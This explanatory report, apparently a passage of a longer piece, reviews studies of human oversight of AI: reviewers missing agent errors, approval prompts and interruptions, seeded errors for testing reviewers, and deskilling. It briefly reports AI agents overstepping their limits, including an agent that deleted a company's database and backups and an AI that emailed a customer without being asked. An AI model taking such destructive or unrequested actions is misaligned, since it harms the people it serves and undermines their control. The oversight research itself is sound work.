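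The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between displays, which may explain some of the gap.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked this checklist to the relevant steps, screenshots and websites. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's averages.

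| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after catching one (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary display. They found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the sample is so small that this could be chance. They were also more confident when they were wrong with the new display, and more confident after missing an error than after catching one.

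Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence of a right answer, because it often produces wrong ones. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and sensible-looking steps lead to 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing sensible steps should then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error only from 50% to 47%, which is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9). In the aquarium task, it made sense to look up the prices, multiply by the number of visits and compare the total with the cost of passes, but the agent went wrong by estimating one of the prices.

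It is also hard to see from a record what the agent failed to do, such as scroll down a page or look for a better source. The new display didn't solve this problem, and it showed a green tick when the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if the report was wrong. Participants often checked whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### Watching and interrupting

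Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

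Anthropic sees this mainly as a change of strategy. Experienced users let routine steps run without approval and intervene when something goes wrong, so they may be using their attention better. Anthropic had Claude identify the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the results lend some support to this view. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

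Users could be growing complacent despite these figures. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, and so seldom needs to interrupt. Once approvals are off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent, so the interruption rate could rise even if people were paying less attention. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving actions.

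Neither rate measures how many of the agent's mistakes people caught. Researchers could measure this by planting the same errors in sessions with new and experienced users and comparing how many each group catches. Both readings might be partly right. Experience could help users see that an agent has misunderstood the task but make them less likely to examine individual commands.

Long tasks make continuous watching less realistic. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could effectively watch a process in which little happens. Eight of the 12 participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they would want to do other things while the agent worked and come back later, which would mean inspecting a record of its work instead of watching it act.

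### Fewer decisions and less for the agent to damage

If attention runs out after dozens of prompts, a supervisor should save it for the few actions that nobody can undo. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions takes two irreversible ones on average. A person who approves only those two can spend several minutes on each. The share varies with the job and will be much higher for an agent that answers customers' emails all day.

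Those few prompts need to give the reviewer enough information to decide. For the invoice file, the reviewer would need to see what it contained and what the user had said the auditor could receive. *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests showing whether the user can undo the action, and using stronger warnings or a second confirmation where recovery would be difficult.

Users can make some decisions once, before the agent starts. Yan had a third group of 35 participants set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions, and they then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. The "never" rules stopped all 31 of the overreaching actions they covered. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of overreach, less than the participants who reviewed every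 action, though this comparison isn't fully randomized because Yan added some of the 35 after random assignment had ended.

A supervisor can also make more actions reversible. The agent can move files to a bin instead of deleting them, work on a copy of the database, or put emails in an outbox that holds them for an hour. Mistakes will still get through, but people will have time to find and correct them.

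Limiting what the agent can reach protects against errors that nobody notices. Willison favours giving the agent no access to data or tools that could do serious harm. Anthropic describes isolating an agent in a sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. At PocketOS, the agent could delete the company's backups along with its database. Keeping backups beyond its reach might have made the 30-hour outage much shorter.

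The insurer's error profile included a case where the AI emailed a customer without being asked. An approval prompt might have stopped the email if the reviewer was still reading the prompts. If the insurer removes the AI's permission to send email and has a claims handler send the finished letters, the AI can't make that mistake even when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

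## Reducing over-reliance on AI answers

A supervisor can change the review process, for example by asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's, or by showing them how confident the AI is. Such changes often affect how readily people accept correct answers as well as wrong ones, so a fair test has to measure both effects.

### How to score a remedy

Suppose reviewers check 100 AI outputs, 90 correct and 10 wrong. They currently accept 85 of the correct ones and reject 5 of the wrong ones. The table gives illustrative figures for three effects a remedy might have.

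| Reviewers | Correct outputs accepted, of 90 | Wrong outputs rejected, of 10 | Judged correctly, of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 85 | 5 | 90 | 1.59 |
| More distrustful | 66 | 8 | 74 | 1.46 |
| More trusting | 88 | 3 | 91 | 1.49 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 84 | 7 | 91 | 2.03 |

A supervisor who counted only rejected errors would choose the remedy that makes people distrustful, even though it makes them reject 24 correct outputs instead of 6 or fewer. Overall accuracy can also mislead, since it is 91% in both of the last two rows even though the trusting reviewers accepted seven errors and the discerning ones only three.

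Here, distrust stops three more errors and causes 19 more needless rejections, so it is still worthwhile if an error that gets through does more than about six times as much harm as a needless rejection. But a manager could get much the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter.

When people answer before they see the AI's advice, researchers can use a narrower pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Both should be close to 100%. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start don't count, because the advice could hardly have changed the outcome.

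### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the AI's can consider the evidence without the AI's conclusion in mind, and will notice if the two answers differ. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions this way. The physicians then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. But even though they had answered first, they kept their correct answer in only 64.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

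Other studies also found that having people answer before they see the AI's answer offers limited protection. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people judged possible skin cancers before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Their average accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, but it fell on every case where the AI was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their estimates about halfway toward the AI's on average, and they moved further under time pressure.

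None of these studies had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so they can't show how much the first step helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes such a step for accountants but treats its effect as an open question, because recording an estimate might also harden a mistaken first view. In a small comparison in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who brought in a diagnostic AI after forming their own hypotheses agreed with it more than those who worked alongside it throughout, and were no more accurate.

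When people judge independently of the AI and someone else settles disagreements, they have no chance to defer to the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a method of this kind with more than 50,000 choices people had made while seeing an AI's advice and explanations. Independent judgement did better, except where people were no more accurate than a coin flip.

Either version requires a person to decide every case unaided. If a claims handler needs three minutes to check a draft and ten to decide a claim from scratch, judging first would add 167 hours a day to the 50 the insurer already spends checking its 1,000 drafts. The extra time may be justified for large refusals, but not for every claim.

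### Forced pauses and questions

Designers can also interrupt reviewers who are about to accept an AI's answer, in the hope of making them think first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least.

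A newer experiment with generative AI had much less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, with errors planted in three. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth was asked no questions.

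The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than the group that considered changes. But neither differed significantly from the group without questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the questions reduced over-reliance. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work.

The paper's analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks ranks the four groups for accuracy in exactly the opposite order from the raw results. It also gives the opposite result for which tasks people found harder. One of the two analyses may have the scores reversed. If it is the adjusted one, the questions about assumptions did help.

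Participants in all four groups rated their overall workload similarly, but these ratings don't measure time. Even a 30-second pause on each of the insurer's 1,000 daily drafts adds up to more than eight hours a day.

### Displayed confidence

A confidence score takes almost no effort to read, and reviewers could use it to decide which answers to check most carefully, but an AI's stated confidence is often only slightly lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

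*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Showing people how the AI had done on earlier cases like the current one improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Stating its overall accuracy, the usual practice, did not. The insurer could similarly use its error profile to add a note to each draft, such as "on files over 50 pages, the AI missed a document in one case in twelve".

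Showing people the AI's ordinary confidence levels has had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), it helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. In an experiment with law school admission questions, described below, showing the probability of each possible answer slightly reduced people's use of correct advice and gave no overall gain.

### The 2026 nudge trial

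After their earlier trial of AI-trained physicians, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy for over-reliance in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all trained to use AI, to two groups. All of them worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

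One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge put a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and added a numerical rating and a coloured light to each recommendation below.

The rating was the average of scores from three AI models. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and each score was the model's stated confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, scores of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

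Reviewers, who didn't know which group each physician was in, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

This is good evidence that the nudge improved the physicians' work on this mix of cases, but weaker evidence that it improved their judgement of the AI, because the score pools flawed and sound recommendations. If each case counts equally, a gain of 7.6 points could mean a gain of 15.2 points on the flawed cases and no change on the others, or a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of almost 5 on the sound ones. With half the recommendations wrong, a nudge that only made people more suspicious could raise the score, but the same nudge might do harm where only one recommendation in 25 is wrong.

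The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one worked. Gurney and colleagues' results suggest it was the coloured lights, since a statement of overall accuracy had no effect by itself in their study. If so, the remedy is largely a second check by machine, and it will work only as well as the models' ratings. Other models may recognise planted errors more easily than mistakes that models share. One of the three raters was also the model that had written the advice.

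Reading a coloured light takes a second or two, but a red light should lead to more checking. The registered plan was a session of about 75 minutes for both groups, so the gain came within the same time limit.

### The dispute over explanations

Early experiments mostly found that explanations made an AI's answers more convincing rather than helping reviewers find the flaws in them. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), people who also saw the AI's forecast of what would happen overrode only 29.1% of its wrong recommendations, apparently a smaller share than people who didn't see the forecast.

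*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a way to reconcile such results. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. If verifying an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people won't check it, and the explanation can only persuade them to accept the answer. An explanation that makes checking easier gives them a reason to check.

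In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that 60% of ChatGPT-5's answers were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
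| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved both parts of the measure, and people who had them did better than the AI alone, but they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

In a separate experiment, 100 people solved visual pattern puzzles, most of them with an AI's help. Those who saw explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 84.2% of the AI's correct answers but corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities instead followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. In a third experiment, 27 people solved the same kind of puzzle in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to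 49.8%. Adding an explanation barely changed their accuracy, which was 48.8%, but made them more confident.

This pattern fits the idea that explanations help when they make checking easier. A reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the question, but must still match a paragraph about shapes against the picture. However, the experiments had only 20 people in each group and used different models. It is also unclear why the AI's explanations would have made checking so much easier than the experts' did.

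*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 101 radiologists each assessed 20 cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a plain answer.

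Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's errors, but their figures give little support for this. Radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses given with reasoning and between 25% and 31% of those given as a plain answer. The reasoning had a clearer advantage when the diagnosis was correct. Radiologists then followed it 91% to 94% of the time with reasoning and 81% to 90% with a plain answer. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often with reasoning (80% against 75%), but an analysis that adjusted for this still favoured reasoning.

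A list of five possible diagnoses did much worse. When its top suggestion was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list looks complete and discourages people from considering other diagnoses. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63, a difference that adds about half a minute of reading per case at 250 words a minute.

More detail can also persuade people to trust an AI's answer without helping them check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photos and specifications. Showing what the AI had concluded from each source made people follow its advice more often, whether or not it was right, but only when the two conclusions agreed. People took the agreement as proof, although the researchers had chosen cases where agreement was unrelated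 to accuracy. In a real system, agreement might well be a sign of accuracy. *From Text to Trust* (2025), by contrast, found that long AI-written analyses had no effect, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time.

If an AI system advises an insurer to refuse a claim, the explanation "the policy excludes this damage" adds little information. An explanation that quotes the exclusion and names the photo showing the damage gives the claims handler two things to look up.

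### Links to evidence

A link to a source lets the reviewer compare the answer with something the AI did not write. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people over-relied less on answers that came with sources, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But sources may also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes in its review of this work.

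The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study had to say whether each source supported the AI's answer. Their judgement was informative. By majority vote, the AI was right on 92.9% of questions with at least one supporting source, and on 65.8% of the others. The trouble came with wrong answers that seemed to have support:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
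| Physician wrong, AI right: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing sources, so these differences may partly reflect harder questions, and the bottom row rests on 48 decisions. Even when a passage supports the AI's answer, it may leave out an exception on the next page. Besides checking that the source supports the answer, the insurer's reviewers would need to look for evidence against it in the rest of the file. This takes longer than following a link, but it would give them a chance to catch omissions.

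### Warnings and training

A permanent disclaimer that the AI can make mistakes takes no time after the first reading, and people soon stop noticing it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the AI's least certain words highlighted, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each remedy reduced over-reliance in at least some settings, but generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In some groups, people became more confident after a poor decision about whether to trust the AI.

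Courses in using AI have a similar weakness. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores despite their 20 hours of training. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The nudge improved results among physicians who already had such training, which suggests the training had left room for improvement.

Practice with feedback may teach people when to rely on an AI better than instruction. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each round adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. A supervisor could run such a session in an hour using past cases. In ordinary work, feedback often comes late or not at all, so people have less chance to learn this way.

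The same experiment found no sign that correct advice was more persuasive than incorrect advice. Its participants seem to have learned how often to trust the AI, but not in which cases. A claims handler who knows that 96% of drafts are correct has good reason to accept the next one. To catch the other 4%, the handler also needs practice at spotting the mistakes in the error profile, for example by comparing the list of documents in a long file with those the draft mentions.

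## Keeping reviewers attentive, skilled and tested

A claims handler who reads AI drafts carefully in the first week may read them less carefully a year later. Checking takes effort, and when the AI is nearly always right, that effort seldom changes the decision. The handler also decides fewer claims from scratch and may gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise a bad decision.

### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

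In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The more reliable an AI becomes, the more an employer has to pay people to keep checking it properly. According to Wharton's summary of their research, a rational employer may then limit its use of AI, stop checking and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

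A simple model used by Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, shows where the cost comes from. Let e be the reviewer's effort, from 0 (approving everything unread) to 1 (full attention), and suppose the detection rate equals e. Effort costs the reviewer e²/2, so each extra bit of attention is harder than the last. The employer pays a reward, R, for every draft that is correct after review. A draft is correct unless the AI got it wrong and the reviewer missed the error, so the reviewer's expected gain per draft is

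R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e²/2

Raising e slightly increases the expected reward at a rate of pR and the cost of effort at a rate of e. The reviewer does best where the two are equal:

e = pR

To keep effort at 0.6, the employer must pay a reward R of 12 for every correct draft when the AI's error rate is 5%, and 120 when it is 0.5%. If full effort, which costs 0.5 in these units, represents three minutes' work, these rewards equal 72 minutes' pay and 12 hours' pay.

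The reward has to be this large because checking barely changes how often the reviewer earns it. At an error rate of 0.5%, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns it for 99.5% of drafts, and one who checks with an effort of 0.6 earns it for 99.8%. Fining reviewers for each error they miss would give them the same incentive at far less cost to the employer. But the model doesn't allow fines, and few people would take a job in which missing one error could cost them 12 hours' pay.

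Routing also changes how large a reward reviewers need to stay attentive. In this model, the insurer needs a reward of 15 to keep effort at 0.6 across all its drafts, of which 4% are wrong. A reward of about 6 is enough for the 300 lowest-confidence drafts, where errors are more common, while the 700 high-confidence drafts would require more than 50. This fits Bastani and Cachon's advice to favour AI systems that are predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look for errors.

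### Can a cleverer payment rule avoid the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether the final outputs are right, the average payment needed to keep a reviewer's effort above a fixed level grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. The result covers fixed rewards per correct draft, random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other reviewers. With a fixed reward, the payment grows at least as fast as 1/p. Across all these rules, for a reviewer who values every extra pound equally, it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which rises much more slowly. When the error rate drops from 5% to 0.5%, 1/p rises tenfold but its logarithm rises by only 77%.

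The general proof assumes that a single payment rule has to work at every error rate, but an employer who knows the error rate can tailor the rule to it. At 0.5%, for example, the insurer could pay a bonus of about 179 for each batch of 200 drafts that contains no errors after review. By our calculation, this would keep effort at 0.6 for an average payment of 0.6 per draft, compared with about 120 under the fixed reward. But someone would have to check whether all 200 drafts were right, which is the job the insurer wanted the reviewers to do.

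The model also assumes that reviewers weigh only effort against money. Many people take pride in their work or worry about harming a customer, so keeping them attentive may take less money than the formula implies. Still, some evidence suggests that effort falls as AI improves. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an older experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with an AI's help. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved their own skills.

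### Paying people to catch seeded errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to reward reviewers for catching seeded errors, which are known errors placed among the real outputs. Suppose 5% of the items are seeded errors, and the employer pays a bonus of 12 for each one a reviewer corrects. If reviewers can't tell which items are seeded, their expected gain per item is

0.05 × 12 × e − e²/2

and they do best at e = 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. The AI's own error rate has dropped out of the calculation, so effort stays at 0.6 however good the AI becomes. The average bonus is 0.05 × 12 × 0.6 = 0.36 per item, or about two minutes' pay.

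Employers could instead pay reviewers a bonus for catching real errors. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a bonus depends on what the reviewer changed as well as on the final result. At an error rate of 0.5%, the bonus would have to be 120, or 12 hours' pay. A reviewer would earn about three bonuses per 1,000 drafts, so the average cost would again be 0.36 per draft, but the reviewer might go weeks without one. With seeded errors, the same reviewer earns about 30 smaller bonuses per 1,000 drafts, and the employer already knows the right answers. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may offset the prevalence effect.

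Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated reviewers, who labelled data for statistical studies. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%, but the savings depend on how the researchers programmed the reviewers to behave. In another simulation, reviewers responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, and their effort fell in proportion.

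### Making seeded errors realistic and safe

Seeded errors stop working if reviewers can recognise them, because a reviewer's effort on an ordinary draft depends on how likely they think it is to be seeded. If small clues lower that estimate from 5% to 4%, effort on ordinary drafts falls from 0.6 to 0.48. If reviewers can always tell which drafts are seeded, they will correct the seeded errors and approve everything else unread.

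Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make seeded errors. One is to reuse real mistakes that people have already corrected. These look authentic, but the insurer needs a large enough stock of them, and a reviewer may remember a case. The other is to alter a correct draft, which is easier to do in bulk but may produce mistakes the AI would never make. Numerical errors need particular care, because a diligent reviewer might reasonably accept a repair estimate that is £5 too high but would easily spot one that is £50,000 too high.

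The seeded errors should also resemble the AI's own mistakes. Most of the mistakes in the insurer's error profile are overlooked documents and misread images, so most of the seeded errors should be too. If the insurer seeds only wrong totals, reviewers will learn to check the arithmetic instead.

A bonus for catching errors could also encourage reviewers to flag every draft. The model leaves out false alarms, so it can't be used to estimate how serious this problem would be. Paying the bonus only when the reviewer also supplies the right answer helps, because reviewers can't earn it by flagging drafts at random. The insurer could also withhold bonuses from anyone who flags too many correct drafts.

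Above all, a seeded error must never reach a customer. If the insurer adds 50 a day and reviewers catch 60%, they will approve the other 20. Sending those out would raise the number of wrong decisions reaching customers from 16 to 36. The insurer therefore needs a system that removes every seeded draft after review, whatever the reviewer decided. It is safer to build each draft from a copy of a closed claim with no working payment or postal details, so that a failure to remove it can't pay or refuse anyone. Reading 50 extra drafts at three minutes each takes two and a half hours a day.

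### Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Seeded errors also let the insurer estimate the detection rate. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, and the true rate is likely between about 46% and 72%. After 20 days and 1,000 seeded errors, that range narrows to between 57% and 63%. Estimates for individuals are less precise. A reviewer who catches 60 of 100 in a month could have a true rate from 50% to 69%, so the insurer shouldn't read much into small differences between colleagues.

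The insurer can use this rate to estimate how many real errors escape. If reviewers catch 24 real errors a day and their detection rate is 60%, the AI makes about 24 / 0.6 = 40, so about 16 escape. But if the seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones and reviewers catch 90% of them, the same calculation gives about 27 errors, and the insurer would believe that only about 3 escape when the true number is still 16.

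A method that uses only real errors avoids this problem. Two reviewers read the same drafts without seeing each other's comments, and someone confirms which of their objections are right. Suppose one finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The second reviewer caught 18 of the first one's 30 errors, or 60%. If that is also the share of all errors the second reviewer catches, the total is 24 / 0.6 = 40. In general,

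estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so about four remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching and marking some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small, the true number left could be anywhere from zero to about nine through chance alone.

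The method assumes that an error one reviewer missed is no harder than average for the other to find, which is often false. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 invented policy clauses, and neither reviewer opens the policy to check them. The counts stay at 30, 24 and 18 and the estimate stays at 40, but the true total is 60 and 24 errors remain. Smaller differences in difficulty also make the estimate too low, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, and the large overlap makes their search look more complete than it was. The two radiologists in the Danish screening study shared many misses in this way. The estimate can also be too high if one reviewer concentrates on arithmetic and the other on missing documents, because they will find few of the same errors.

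Reading every draft twice doubles the labour, so the insurer might do it for only one day's drafts each month. Specialists would still need to check a random sample against the full claim files occasionally, as they did for the error profile, because seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought to plant, and two ordinary reviewers can miss the same thing.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

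The most discussed evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this kind of AI. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The margin of error for this six-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

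The study didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the kind of patients examined without AI, or a seasonal difference, could explain some or all of the drop. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They suggested that doctors with AI may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, and argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

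A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

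| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse without AI at the end than at the start. But the trial doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

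Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether polyp-detecting AI weakens doctors' skills. They are also a mild test of skill loss, because the doctors still carried out every examination themselves. A claims handler who only approves drafts instead of deciding claims loses much more practice.

People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin of programmers learning a new software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse at reading and debugging code unaided, which are the skills they would need to review an AI's code. The paper also cites a study of high school students who solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, once it was taken away, scored lower than classmates who had never had it.

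Learning with AI doesn't always do harm. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with polyp-detecting AI later scored better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who trained without it. The study looked back at only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain the result. One possible reason for the contrast with coding is that a marker on a screen shows trainees what to look for, while an AI that writes the code lets them skip the thinking.

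Some skills fade faster than others. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. An employer who tests only whether reviewers can still do the routine steps of a job could therefore miss a more serious loss of thinking skills.

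### A model of how much practice people need

Singh and colleagues model how a worker's skill changes when an AI does part of the job better than the worker would. Over one period,

change in skill = (1 − π) × (α − s) × [φπh − γ(1 − h)]

The terms are:

- s is the worker's skill and α is the AI's capability, measured on the same scale.
- π is the AI's failure rate, the chance that it can't do the job by itself and a person has to.
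- h is the share of the work that goes through the worker, by hand or in deep review, instead of being left to the AI.
- φ is how fast the worker learns.
- γ is how fast unused skill fades.

Skill holds steady when the learning and fading inside the square brackets cancel out, which gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies this formula to several professions. For software development, Bauer sets γ at 0.55, φ at 0.60 and π at 0.30. The required share is then 0.55 / (0.18 + 0.55), or 75%. If we keep the same learning and fading rates but let the AI improve, the share rises:

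| AI's failure rate (π) | Share of work that must go through people |
|---|---|
| 30% | 75% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 1% | 99% |

The share rises because, under the model's assumptions, people learn only from cases where the AI fails, and a better AI fails less often. For radiology, where Bauer puts the failure rate at 10%, the required share is 92%.

Bauer chose the model's inputs by judgement, guided by published studies, so these percentages are not estimates of what real workers need. They also depend heavily on how much people are assumed to learn from checking. If checking a correct output teaches half as much as dealing with a failure, the figure for radiology falls from 92% to 67%. In a rival model from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people keep most of their ability by doing just 20% of tasks without AI. That is a looser goal than losing no skill, but the gap between 20% and 92% shows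 how little we can conclude from the models without better data. *The enrichment paradox* also predicts that skill collapses suddenly once the AI's capability passes a threshold, then recovers very slowly. If that is right, an employer who waits for clear signs of decline may act too late.

Employers may also have too little reason to pay for practice. In Singh and colleagues' basic model, where workers can't change jobs, an employer will need people's skill less often as the AI becomes more reliable, so it involves them less. That cuts their practice just as they need more of it to stay competent. When workers can change jobs, they may take their skills to a competitor, which further discourages employers from investing in practice. But workers also prefer jobs that build skill, and if that preference is strong enough, employers may invest more to recruit and keep them.

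### Practising without the AI

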